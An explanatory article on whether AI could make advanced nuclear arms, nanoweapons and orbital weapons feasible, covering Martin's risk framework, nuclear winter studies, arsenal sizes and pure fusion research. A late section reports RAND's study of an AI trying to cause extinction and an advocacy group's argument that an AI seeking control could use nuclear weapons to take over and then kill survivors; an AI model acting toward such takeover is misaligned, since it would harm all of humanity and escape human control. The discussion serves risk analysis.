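# Advanced Nuclear Arms, Nanoweapons and Orbital Weapons: Could AI Make Them Threats to Human Survival?

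## What are these weapons, and why are they called long-term threats?

Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons are three classes of largely hypothetical weapon that some writers on existential risk expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make feasible over the coming decades. These writers argue that AI able to do much of the work of scientists, engineers and factory workers could remove the technical obstacles that have so far kept such weapons from being built. A war fought with them might then kill more people than a nuclear war would today.

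*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) sorts eight weapons technologies that AI could assist into near-term, intermediate and long-term threats. It classes advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons as long-term, at 10 to 30 years. Martin wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose main concern is preventing suffering on a vast scale. The paper covers how people might misuse powerful AI, rather than the risk of AI acting against their wishes.

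Advanced nuclear arms would improve on present nuclear weapons in one of several ways. The most radical is the pure fusion weapon, a hypothetical device that would start fusion without a fission explosion. It would need no fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every known nuclear weapon requires. The other improvements are matters of degree. Automated factories might produce many more warheads, designers might raise the yield (the energy a weapon releases, measured in kilotons or megatons of TNT), and missiles might become so accurate or stealthy that they could destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground. More warheads would make a nuclear war worse, and more accurate missiles may make one more likely to start.

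A nanoweapon is a weapon made of molecular machines or produced by atomically precise manufacturing (APM), a proposed technology that would build large objects from molecules placed with atomic precision. The term does not cover the ordinary nanomaterials in today's arms. The most feared version is a microscopic machine that makes copies of itself from whatever material surrounds it. Nobody has built one, and scientists have long disagreed about whether anybody could.

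Orbital weapons are a loose class of weapons that are based in space, or use objects in space, to strike targets on Earth or in orbit. Martin calls the class "orbital bombardment and other wild cards", and his examples range from energy weapons based on new applications of physics to steering asteroids towards Earth.

### Catastrophe, risk factors and deterrence

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the pace of research at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever form the system takes. Martin allows for both generally intelligent systems that plan and understand their strategic position, and narrower tools that match or beat humans at particular tasks but cannot fully replace human control.

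The best-known definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome is called an existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's account, neither a world war with conventional weapons nor a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would qualify, because humanity as a whole could recover.

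Two of the three weapon classes were on Bostrom's list of ways humanity might come to a sudden end. He ranked the items roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a starting point for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear holocaust second, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence (fourth), an engineered pathogen (fifth) and a nanotechnology accident (sixth). He thought a destructive replicating machine would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, and harder to regulate than a nuclear weapon because it would need neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous plants.

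A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without ending humanity itself. Martin gives the example of a world war that kills a billion people and leaves almost every country with dangerous bioweapons technology. Humanity survives the war but is then much less likely to survive the next century. The distinction matters for all three weapons because a weapon that could never kill everyone might still start, widen or prolong a war that leads to something worse.

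Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide this ability because an attacker cannot count on finding them all. While both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. If one side loses it, the other may be tempted to launch a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. The weaker side knows this, so it has a reason to launch early in a crisis.

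A new weapon can therefore raise the danger of nuclear war before anyone fires it, whether or not rivals' fears about it are correct. In the most destructive of Martin's illustrative stories, the United States and China are at war over Taiwan, and each fears that the other's missile defences or nanotechnology may have left it unable to retaliate.

### How the three came to be grouped together

Martin started from a 2019 survey by Clarke and colleagues, which asked researchers to divide their probabilities among several kinds of AI catastrophe. By the median estimates, about 40 per cent of the probability fell on war, misuse and "other" scenarios rather than the more familiar one in which AI systems seize power. The respondents had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale of 7. Martin wrote stories about these neglected scenarios, judged war the largest threat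 among them, and then asked which weapons AI might add to a war.

He identified eight threats. He expects the near-term ones, bioweapons and cyberattacks, within about five years. Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and faster weapons research are intermediate threats, which fall between five years from now and the arrival of transformative AI. The other three, advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons, are long-term threats.

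The groups differ mainly in how much they depend on hardware. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), a short summary of Martin's work, contrasts AI-designed pathogens and cyber operations with self-replicating nanoweapons and automated weapons factories. The Center argues that threats that depend mostly on software face fewer practical barriers and so may arrive sooner.

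The figure of 10 to 30 years was Martin's assumption about when transformative AI would be broadly deployed. He judged that all three weapons would have to wait for that deployment, so "long-term" here means "not before transformative AI". He did not work the figure out from the engineering of warheads, molecular machines or spacecraft. Anyone who expects transformative AI earlier or later than Martin did would move the date accordingly.

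Martin's report seems to be about a year older than its citation date. The Center's citation entry gives 14 October 2024, and an entry on its blog followed on 6 November, but the latest dated item among the report's links is a news story of 28 August 2023 about Replicator, an American military drone programme. Counted from 2023, the estimate covers roughly 2033 to 2053, and Martin's remarks on what AI can already do describe the systems of 2023.

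### Five steps and nine questions

Martin breaks the path from an AI technology to the end of civilisation into five steps:

1. AI becomes capable enough to contribute to the weapon.
2. Somebody has the intent and the practical means to build and deploy it.
3. A war starts, possibly because of the weapon.
4. The war escalates to extreme levels, again possibly because of the weapon.
5. The total war ends in a civilisation-ending catastrophe.

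Each step is conditional on the ones before it. With C for capability, B for building, W for war, E for escalation and X for catastrophe, the probability of going the whole way is

P(C) × P(B given C) × P(W given C, B) × P(E given C, B, W) × P(X given C, B, W, E).

The combined probability falls quickly as steps are added. If each of the five steps had an even chance, multiplying them would give one in 32, or about 3 per cent. Martin does not estimate these probabilities for any weapon, so the chain can be used as a checklist but not as a forecast.

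The product also leaves out wars that start for reasons unrelated to new weapons, which a new weapon could still make deadlier. Martin gives the example of nuclear yields rising a thousandfold, from megatons to gigatons. He thinks this would probably do little to raise tensions but would increase the existential risk from a nuclear war that began over something else. For the background risk, he uses a very rough figure of 1 per cent for extinction from a major war, which Stephen Clare and Rani Martin drew from historical data on battle deaths. He does not say whether the figure applies to each war or to a span of years. The risk a new weapon adds is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it.

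Nine questions add detail to the steps. Questions 1 to 3 concern capability, 4 to 6 concern building the weapons, 7 and 8 concern the outbreak and escalation of war, and 9 concerns the outcome. A "yes" to any question means more danger. In Martin's answers for the long-term group, shortened below, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Question | Advanced nuclear arms | Nanoweapons | Orbital weapons |
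|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will AI have the intellectual capability soon? | Probably no; tied to faster technology in general | "Plausibly yes", but "closer to ASI"; needs creative new science | No; tied to general automation |
| 2. Will the capability come before general transformative AI? | Maybe | "Likely" for self-replicating forms | Plausibly no |
| 3. Could AI automate the research? | No, though better simulations may help | Maybe; may need physical feedback, and good data are scarce | Maybe |
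| 4. Can the weapon do without advances in hardware? | No | No | No |
| 5. If not, could AI automate production? | No; complex and hazardous work | Probably no; physical constraints unclear | No |
| 6. Is there no effective opposition or treaty? | Probably none; norms against proliferation are weakening | No drive to develop it now; limits on its spread are plausible | There is a treaty: the Outer Space Treaty |
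| 7. Are there no effective countermeasures? | None without enormous advances in missile defence | Unknown | Some possible, if anti-satellite technology advances |
| 8. Would it cause or escalate a war? | Yes, through cheap pure fusion or an accurate, low-warning first strike | Yes; targeted use or a laboratory leak | Yes; any use would probably trigger global conflict |
| 9. Would it be more destructive than a nuclear war? | Plausibly yes, if total megatonnage rises | Yes, plausibly far worse | Yes, plausibly far worse |

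The only outright "unknown" concerns countermeasures to nanoweapons. This gap matters because the danger of a self-replicating weapon depends on whether there is a good defence against it.

Some other cells for nanoweapons are hard to interpret. "Plausibly yes" to a capability arriving soon fits poorly with "closer to ASI". "Likely" before general transformative AI contradicts Martin's explanation of the question, where he cites molecular nanotechnology as something that probably has to wait for advanced general AI. That explanation fits his long-term label better than the cells do. The eighth answer for orbital weapons covers only what would follow if somebody used one, but the question was also whether having one would make war more likely.

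The group is long-term because of rows 4 and 5. All three weapons need physical things that do not exist yet, and Martin doubts that AI could soon take over making them. The obstacles behind the "no" answers overlap heavily, so capable general AI combined with capable robots would change most of the first five rows at once.

Martin gives orbital weapons his most severe assessment for destructiveness, plausibly far worse than nuclear war. They are also among the least feasible weapons, because the capability is not close, they need space-capable hardware, and nobody can yet automate advanced operations in space. Cyberattacks are much more feasible, since they are mostly software and states almost certainly have them under development, but Martin doubts they could do more harm than a nuclear war unless the world had become very heavily automated. Orbital weapons would therefore rank near the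 top by worst-case harm but near the bottom by how soon anyone could have them. Neither ranking measures risk, which depends on the whole chain.

### How much weight the ratings can carry

Martin scored each of his stories from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity, and says the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement". The Taiwan war, the one story that features several of these weapons, got 4 for plausibility and 9 for severity. The 4 ranks the story's plausibility against the others and does not mean a 40 per cent chance. It assumes that AI develops somewhat slowly and that people remain in charge of it.

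The weapons table is a separate exercise that gives reasons in nearly every cell, but its conclusions are no firmer. Answering nine questions about each of eight technologies amounts to 72 small research projects, and Martin concedes that he could not examine any of them deeply. He also found surprisingly little earlier research on many of these technologies. The difficulty extends beyond his report. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry describe current methods for assessing the malicious use of AI as fragmented, and say it is often unclear whether people's concerns misjudge its likelihood and severity.

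Martin also leaves out AI that acts against its operators. Separating this from misuse is normal, and Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind also treat misuse and misalignment as separate areas of risk, alongside mistakes and structural risks. But Martin thinks misaligned AI, which he leaves out, may well account for most existential risk. He also admits that the line between misuse and misalignment is blurred, since a misaligned system could also be misused.

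For these weapons, the omission matters most for the question of motive. States have good reasons not to build something that would destroy them along with the enemy, and his sixth question, about treaties and political opposition, assumes a builder who has to take both into account. An AI with its own aims might not share those reasons or face those constraints. His answers about hardware would still apply, because a hostile AI would also need factories and launch sites.

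Martin lists developments that would make him reorder his threats, including several that would bring the long-term group forward. Faster progress in robotics could bring forward orbital weapons and the automation of nuclear engineering. Nuclear research would also move up if nuclear events proved easier to simulate than living things, the opposite of what he assumes. Nanotechnology would move up the most. Some people think that an AI good enough at protein design to produce bioweapons could also work out how to use proteins as scaffolding for non-biological molecular machines. If they are right, Martin writes, nanoweapons would become an imminent worry at the same time as AI-designed bioweapons, which he expected within about five years.

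## Could nuclear war cause human extinction, and would larger arsenals change the answer?

Martin's ninth question is whether each weapon would be more destructive than a nuclear war, which is a high bar. In the more pessimistic climate models, a war between the United States and Russia starves more than five billion people. Even so, most researchers who have studied extinction specifically expect some people to survive. Their reasoning depends partly on the size of today's arsenals, so a large enough build-up could undermine it. The number of warheads and their targets would matter more than the power of each bomb.

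### Today's arsenals and the Cold War peak

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 are in military stockpiles for potential use, and almost all the rest are old American and Russian weapons awaiting dismantlement. States have deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and keep between 2,100 and 2,200 of those on high alert. SIPRI (2026) estimates that Russia has 5,420 warheads in all and the United States 5,042, with China third at 620. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same world total, but this is hardly independent confirmation because the same two analysts lead both counts.

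*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, puts the Cold War peak at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, nearly six times today's figure. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, and Kristensen and Korda think states may soon add warheads faster than they dismantle them. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

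Blast alone could not kill everyone, even if every warhead in the world were used. By textbook figures, a one-megaton airburst wrecks ordinary houses within about 7 kilometres, an area of about 150 square kilometres. If every warhead had that yield (most have less) and the damaged areas did not overlap, they would cover about 1.8 million square kilometres, a little over 1 per cent of the Earth's land. Cities are small and crowded, so the share of people killed would be far larger than the share of land damaged. But to cause extinction, a nuclear war would also have to kill people who live far from the targets.

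### From burning cities to failed harvests

Researchers have studied nuclear winter more than any other way nuclear war could cause human extinction. Nuclear winter is the global cooling and crop failure that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the stable layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. The most recent official review is the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested.

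The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows can blow out some of the flames, but it also breaks buildings open, leaves rubble smouldering and starts new fires. If there is plenty to burn and the weather is favourable, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire with a strong column of hot air rising from it. These fires emit many times more smoke than the mushroom cloud contains.

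How high the soot rises determines how long it stays in the air. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it fairly quickly. In the stratosphere, air mixes very little vertically, and soot can stay for years while it spreads around the world. Soot can also rise by itself, because the dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them.

Less sunlight then reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall changes within 10 to 14 days. Joshua Coupe, a climate scientist who modelled a large war between the United States and Russia, told the earth science magazine Eos that temperatures would fall to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. In the model, sunlight at the surface fell by around 75 per cent in the first couple of years, and average rainfall by about 58 per cent. Monsoons weakened or disappeared.

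Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also thin the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations of a regional war that releases 5 teragrams (million tonnes) of soot and a global war that releases 150. It estimates thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia even after the regional war. Skin cancer would still kill far fewer people than hunger.

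### How many people would starve

Most modern estimates come from a group of climate scientists around Alan Robock at Rutgers University and Brian Toon at the University of Colorado. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues examined six hypothetical wars that produced 5 to 150 teragrams of soot. They ran the resulting climates through models of major crops and wild-caught fish, and added estimates for other food such as livestock.

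Xia and colleagues found that any war producing more than 5 teragrams of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost all countries. Meat and fish could not make up for the lost crops, and wasting less food would help only a little. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

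International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, set out five cases of nuclear war between India and Pakistan in *Nuclear Famine 2022* (2022). The second column below gives the total yield, which is the number of weapons multiplied by the yield of each.

| Weapons used | Total yield | Soot | Direct deaths | Famine deaths by end of year 2 |
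|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 1.5 megatons | 5 teragrams | 27 million | 260 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 3.75 megatons | 16 teragrams | 52 million | 930 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 12.5 megatons | 27 teragrams | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 25 megatons | 37 teragrams | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 50 megatons | 47 teragrams | 164 million | 2.5 billion |

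In every row, famine kills many times more people than the explosions do. The figures assume a world population of 6.7 billion, from a 2010 dataset, so five billion deaths would be about three-quarters of humanity. If the fires put less soot into the stratosphere than the modellers assumed, every number in the last column is too high.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory argued in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) that the soot figures are too high. They simulated the smallest of these wars, from the rise of the fireball through the ignition and spread of the fire to the response of the global climate. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for weather to remove it. They concluded that the long-term effect on climate would be limited, as it has been after large forest fires and volcanic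 eruptions.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares this work with a 2014 study by Mills and colleagues, who side with Robock and Toon. It attributes the gap between them to how each team treats the source of the soot and what kind of fire it expects in a densely populated city. A firestorm can carry soot into the stratosphere, but a fire that moves along a front with the wind mostly does not.

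This makes it hard to average the two sets of results. The online essay *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* blends them, but a commenter objects that an average describes neither case, because a full firestorm forms in only one of the two teams' models. The commenter notes that Nagasaki did not have a firestorm and that many targets in a future war might not either, but guesses that about a hundred firestorms would be enough to cause a serious nuclear winter. That may be a small number in a war with thousands of warheads.

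A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), came from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory. It used the same hundred 15-kiloton weapons but modelled the fire plumes individually. In its simulations, the soot altered the balance of sunlight and heat for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. The size of the cooling remained very uncertain, largely because nobody knows exactly what the smoke would contain.

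The National Academies committee did not settle the question. It ran no models of its own and gave no outcomes for its four scenarios, which involve 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It found that fires and their emissions are among the least certain parts of the analysis. Data on how much burnable material modern cities contain are poor, past city fires may be a bad guide to new ones, and the rate at which rain would remove the soot is "a major unknown". Each later step in the analysis, through to the effect on harvests, adds more uncertainty. The committee's main recommendation was that the rival teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the account of the report in *Arms Control Today*, describes scientists as "divided" in its headline.

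The Los Alamos result is a good reason to doubt that a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs must lead to a global famine. It is much weaker evidence about a war with 2,000 larger bombs, which would hit many more kinds of cities in varied weather. However, the committee points out that many earlier studies assumed arsenals of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist, and that states would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them.

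### Would anyone survive?

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank with a long record in nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

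Of the three methods, nuclear war came out as the least likely to work for such an AI. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. The team could not rule out extinction from pathogens, and judged that mass production of very potent greenhouse gases would be a true extinction threat.

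Michael Vermeer, who led the work, gave the reasons in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for 12,000 warheads to hit them all. Even if an AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Vermeer added that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

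The asteroid comparison is the weakest of these, because nobody knows how much ash humanity could survive. *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, an article on the Federation of American Scientists website, argues, on the opposite side, that extreme cold would eliminate growing seasons for a decade or longer, and that the few survivors would face a radioactive and toxic environment without working infrastructure. But it also describes extinction as debatable.

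Human survival would depend largely on whether people somewhere could keep producing food. Xia and colleagues found shortages in "almost all" countries, but not all, and people might also adapt. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* considers what balanced diets people could assemble from resilient foods after a war that produced 150 teragrams of soot, though these diets would depend on how much industry, energy supply and trade still worked. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* plans food production for New Zealand, assuming all its foreign trade has stopped. These studies make it harder to assume that every group would starve, though they cannot show that a small group would last ten years.

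*Extinction of the human species* largely agrees with RAND that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly. RAND's team counted only the death of every human being as extinction and set aside social collapse, even a permanent collapse, which would still be an existential catastrophe. Nuclear war could still raise the risk of extinction indirectly. In passages reproduced by The Sociable, RAND's team warns that a reduced population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that a hostile actor might combine methods, for example by releasing a pathogen and then firing nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

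The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group argues that an AI that wanted control would not need to kill everybody at once, since conquerors usually win by killing a small fraction of a population. Once in control, the AI could kill the remaining people by any means and at any speed. If that is right, an AI could use nuclear weapons to help it take over even though a nuclear winter would leave survivors. This objection does not affect RAND's estimate of the physical damage.

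### What a much larger arsenal would change

Vermeer's point about farmland holds for 12,000 warheads but would not hold for an unlimited number, so it matters whether states could build many more.

Nuclear powers could probably afford much larger arsenals. A reply to the online essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* accepts that today's arsenals are very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but argues that a renewed arms race could increase the risk. The commenter puts the marginal cost at about $20 million per weapon, or $50–100 million for an intercontinental missile with everything included. When the reply appeared, American military spending was over $700 billion a year, about a thirtieth of national income, compared with about a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s. Returning to the Cold War share would add roughly $1.4 trillion a year, enough to pay for 14,000 more missiles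 annually at $100 million each.

Delays in current weapons programmes suggest that money is not the only constraint. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than planned. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and more of its test launches have failed than succeeded. Automated design and manufacturing might remove such delays, although the supply of fissile material would still limit the number of warheads. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred rate AI-assisted design and production medium to high in importance but medium to low in likelihood over the coming decade or decades. They rate atomically precise manufacturing high in importance but low in likelihood. They describe these ratings as very quick, rough guesses.

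More warheads would not increase the death toll or the severity of a nuclear winter in proportion. In the India–Pakistan table, doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 adds only 27 per cent more soot, probably because the attackers hit the biggest and densest cities first and there is less to burn with each further bomb. According to the National Academies, once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may also reduce sunlight by less and less.

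A huge arsenal would add to the danger mainly by reaching places that a present-day war would spare, such as small towns, farmland and neutral countries, where people would otherwise survive. Covering all the land on Earth with the blast circles described above would take about a million one-megaton warheads, some 80 times today's total and 14 times the Cold War peak. An attacker trying to kill everyone would need fewer, because it could skip the emptiest regions, but no ordinary war aim calls for bombing villages in neutral countries.

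The danger can also grow without any increase in warheads. Aird and Aldred note that growing populations, urbanisation and rising wealth tend to put more burnable material in the cities that would be targets in a war.

### Why many bombs do more damage than one big one

States could instead make each bomb larger. The largest tested was the Tsar Bomba, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. Turchin's *The Dangerous Future of the Nuclear War* gives its yield as 58 megatons (the usual figure is about 50) and says the design could have reached 100 megatons. Turchin also writes that the physicist Edward Teller worked on a 10-gigaton bomb, 100 times as powerful as the Tsar Bomba's full design. According to Turchin, Teller's colleagues feared he would succeed and steered him towards small warheads for submarines.

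Large bombs are an inefficient way to destroy things. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of air, so the distance at which the blast still has a given strength grows only with the cube root of the yield, Y. The damaged area grows with the square of that distance:

radius ∝ Y^(1/3), so area ∝ Y^(2/3)

The distance at which a bomb wrecks buildings grows with the cube root of its yield. A one-gigaton bomb has 1,000 times the yield of a one-megaton bomb, so it wrecks buildings ten times as far away and damages 100 times the area. A thousand separate one-megaton bombs release the same total energy as the one-gigaton bomb but damage ten times the area, provided their circles of damage do not overlap. More generally, dividing a fixed total yield among n equal bombs multiplies the damaged area by n^(1/3).

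The distance at which a bomb causes burns grows somewhat faster with yield than the distance its blast reaches. In an online map of weapon effects that Turchin consulted, ten times the yield gives burns at 2.3 times the distance. By that rule, a gigaton bomb would burn about 150 times the area that a megaton bomb would, though its yield is 1,000 times greater. Both the blast and burn rules probably overestimate the damage from a bomb this size, because its fireball would be taller than the dense part of the atmosphere and would lose much of its energy upwards.

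Targets matter even more than this arithmetic suggests. The 500 weapons in the last row of the India–Pakistan table have a total yield of 50 megatons, about the same as the Tsar Bomba, which the Soviet Union tested over an Arctic island without causing a famine. In the model, 2.5 billion people starve when the same yield is spread over 500 urban targets.

Martin's example differs because yields rise a thousandfold while the number of warheads stays the same. Each warhead would then cover 100 times the area it does now, but the obstacle is weight. The Tsar Bomba weighed 20 tonnes by Turchin's figures. At the same ratio of weight to potential yield, a one-gigaton bomb would weigh 200 tonnes, more than any missile in service could lift.

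The argument that the number of weapons matters more than their yield is less certain for effects that spread around the world. Soot depends on what burns, and a gigaton bomb would wreck some 15,000 square kilometres, an area larger than almost any built-up area on Earth, so much of its heat would fall on countryside. When the yield of the 250 weapons in the table rises 6.7 times, from 15 to 100 kilotons, they produce 2.3 times as much soot, whereas the 2/3 rule would give 3.5 times. Higher yield therefore seems to add even less to soot than to blast damage. The ozone layer may be an exception, since the National Academies committee notes that a bomb's yield and the height of the explosion affect how much smoke and nitrogen oxide enters the upper atmosphere.

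### The case for taking gigaton weapons seriously

Turchin accepts most of this. He calculates that a 10-gigaton bomb would kill nearly everyone within 40 to 50 kilometres, which he calls "far from being an existential risk" and of little use in ordinary warfare. The bomb would weigh about 2,000 tonnes, so its owner would have to leave it in place or move it by sea. He worries about fallout and climate effects, and about discussions of nuclear war that assume the kind of war people imagined in the twentieth century.

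He considers the objection that Cold War scientists already found everything worth finding. He replies that states are only now building some weapons conceived in the 1950s, that secrecy may have left public knowledge decades out of date, and that research slowed after the Cold War for lack of money and tests. A recent test gives the first point some support. Kristensen and Korda report that in October 2025 Russia flew Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres. The test followed several catastrophic failures, and the missile is probably still years from deployment.

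Turchin's cost estimates are less well supported, because they aren't based on engineering. He compares a 10-gigaton bomb with a large nuclear power plant or a major physics project and arrives at around $10 billion. He then assumes that price rises in proportion to yield, so $100 billion would buy a 100-gigaton bomb with current technology, and a richer future world might build a 1,000-gigaton bomb for $1 trillion. By his figures, even the 1,000-gigaton bomb would have only a thousandth of the explosive energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

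He also raises two objections without answering them. Biological weapons might do the same job far more cheaply, and if very advanced AI arrives soon, there may be no time to develop new nuclear weapons before it changes everything else.

### Bombs designed for fallout

For the same total yield, large bombs have neither a disadvantage nor an advantage over smaller ones in producing fallout. The amount of radioactive material a bomb creates grows roughly in line with the energy it gets from fission, so one gigaton bomb would produce about as much as a thousand megaton bombs of similar design.

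Turchin starts from a 100-megaton bomb whose fallout delivers 10 rads an hour (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) over 334,000 square kilometres. He multiplies that area by 100 for a 10-gigaton bomb and gets about 30 million square kilometres, or 6 per cent of the Earth's surface. He calls that dose rate lethal within 24 hours, but a day's exposure would total 240 rads at most, and the textbook dose that kills half of untreated people is around 400. Fallout also weakens quickly, and people can shelter from it. Turchin himself says a larger bomb would throw more debris into the upper atmosphere, where it would have time to decay before coming down, though winds would also carry it much further.

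A salted bomb is a nuclear weapon designed to produce extra fallout and leave a large area uninhabitable. Aird and Aldred found no public evidence that anyone has built one. Material that stays radioactive for years gives off radiation slowly, so each atom does less harm in the first days, when ordinary fallout is at its worst, but more harm later, once people leave their shelters.

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, may be the nearest thing to such a weapon in development. A Russian government document described its purpose as creating "areas of wide radioactive contamination" that nobody could use for a long time. Reported yields range from 2 to 100 megatons, and some analysts speculate that it could carry a salted warhead. Former Russian officers have criticised it as too slow and noisy to avoid interception. If it works, it would threaten coasts and harbours.

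Contaminating the whole planet would take a far larger weapon. It would also kill its builder's own people, so it would make sense, if at all, only as a doomsday threat. The National Academies left fallout out of their study and RAND considered only existing warheads, so neither rules out a weapon built to contaminate the planet.

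## Could AI lead to new kinds of nuclear weapon, or make them easier to build?

AI is more likely to help existing nuclear powers build familiar weapons faster than to produce a new kind. A pure fusion weapon would be the most important new kind, because it would need neither enriched uranium nor plutonium. Physics does not rule it out, but decades of attempts to build one have failed, and the most successful fusion experiments still depend on lasers that fill a very large building.

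### Fissile material is harder to get than know-how

A country that wants its first nuclear weapon needs people who can design it and fissile material to make it from. The material is harder to obtain. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, more than four-fifths of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs took about 4 per cent, even though nobody had designed one before. Much of the basic physics has now been public for decades.

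Enriching uranium takes a specialised industrial plant, and making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to process the spent fuel. Either route needs years of work and equipment that few companies sell, so other governments have a chance to notice and interfere. Arms control relies on these constraints. Exporting countries restrict sales of the machinery, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that declared material has not been diverted.

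A country can acquire nuclear know-how and still be far from building a weapon. By 2003 Libya had bought centrifuge parts and weapon drawings from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it gave up its programme without ever having a working enrichment plant. Expertise still matters, though. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, it killed several nuclear scientists and bombed enrichment sites.

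An AI system that gave expert advice would therefore lower the smaller of the two barriers. To lower the larger one, AI would have to make the plants cheaper or easier to hide, or make fissile material unnecessary.

### The argument about pure fusion

Today's thermonuclear weapons use a fission explosion to ignite their fusion fuel, so they all need some uranium or plutonium. In *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT*, Jones and von Hippel (1998) explained that a compact weapon without this fission trigger would bypass IAEA safeguards, which track fissile material, because it would contain none. Their paper concerns the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), whose text does not say exactly where a fusion experiment becomes a forbidden explosion.

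They were worried about the nuclear powers' own laboratories. Weapons designers who could no longer test bombs had become interested in small fusion experiments, partly to keep up their skills. In the magazine Physics Today, Jones, Kidder and von Hippel (1998) warned that the American programme for maintaining warheads without tests might open a route to pure fusion weapons. Kidder had worked on nuclear weapons and laser fusion at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

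Pure fusion weapons would be dangerous mainly because more countries could build them in secret. Wikipedia's article on the subject, which Aird and Aldred quote at length, also claims that these weapons could have a much greater yield than present ones. Aird and Aldred did not check this claim, and it is a weak reason for concern because weight already limits the yield of the largest bombs more than physics does.

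### What laboratory fusion has achieved

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore comes closest to igniting fusion fuel without a fission explosion. It aims 192 laser beams at a target that holds a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. X-rays from the heated target crush the capsule until the fuel starts to burn.

On 7 April 2025 the facility released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026), beating the record of 5.2 megajoules set in February 2024. A later Russian-language news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), still gives 8.6 megajoules as the record.

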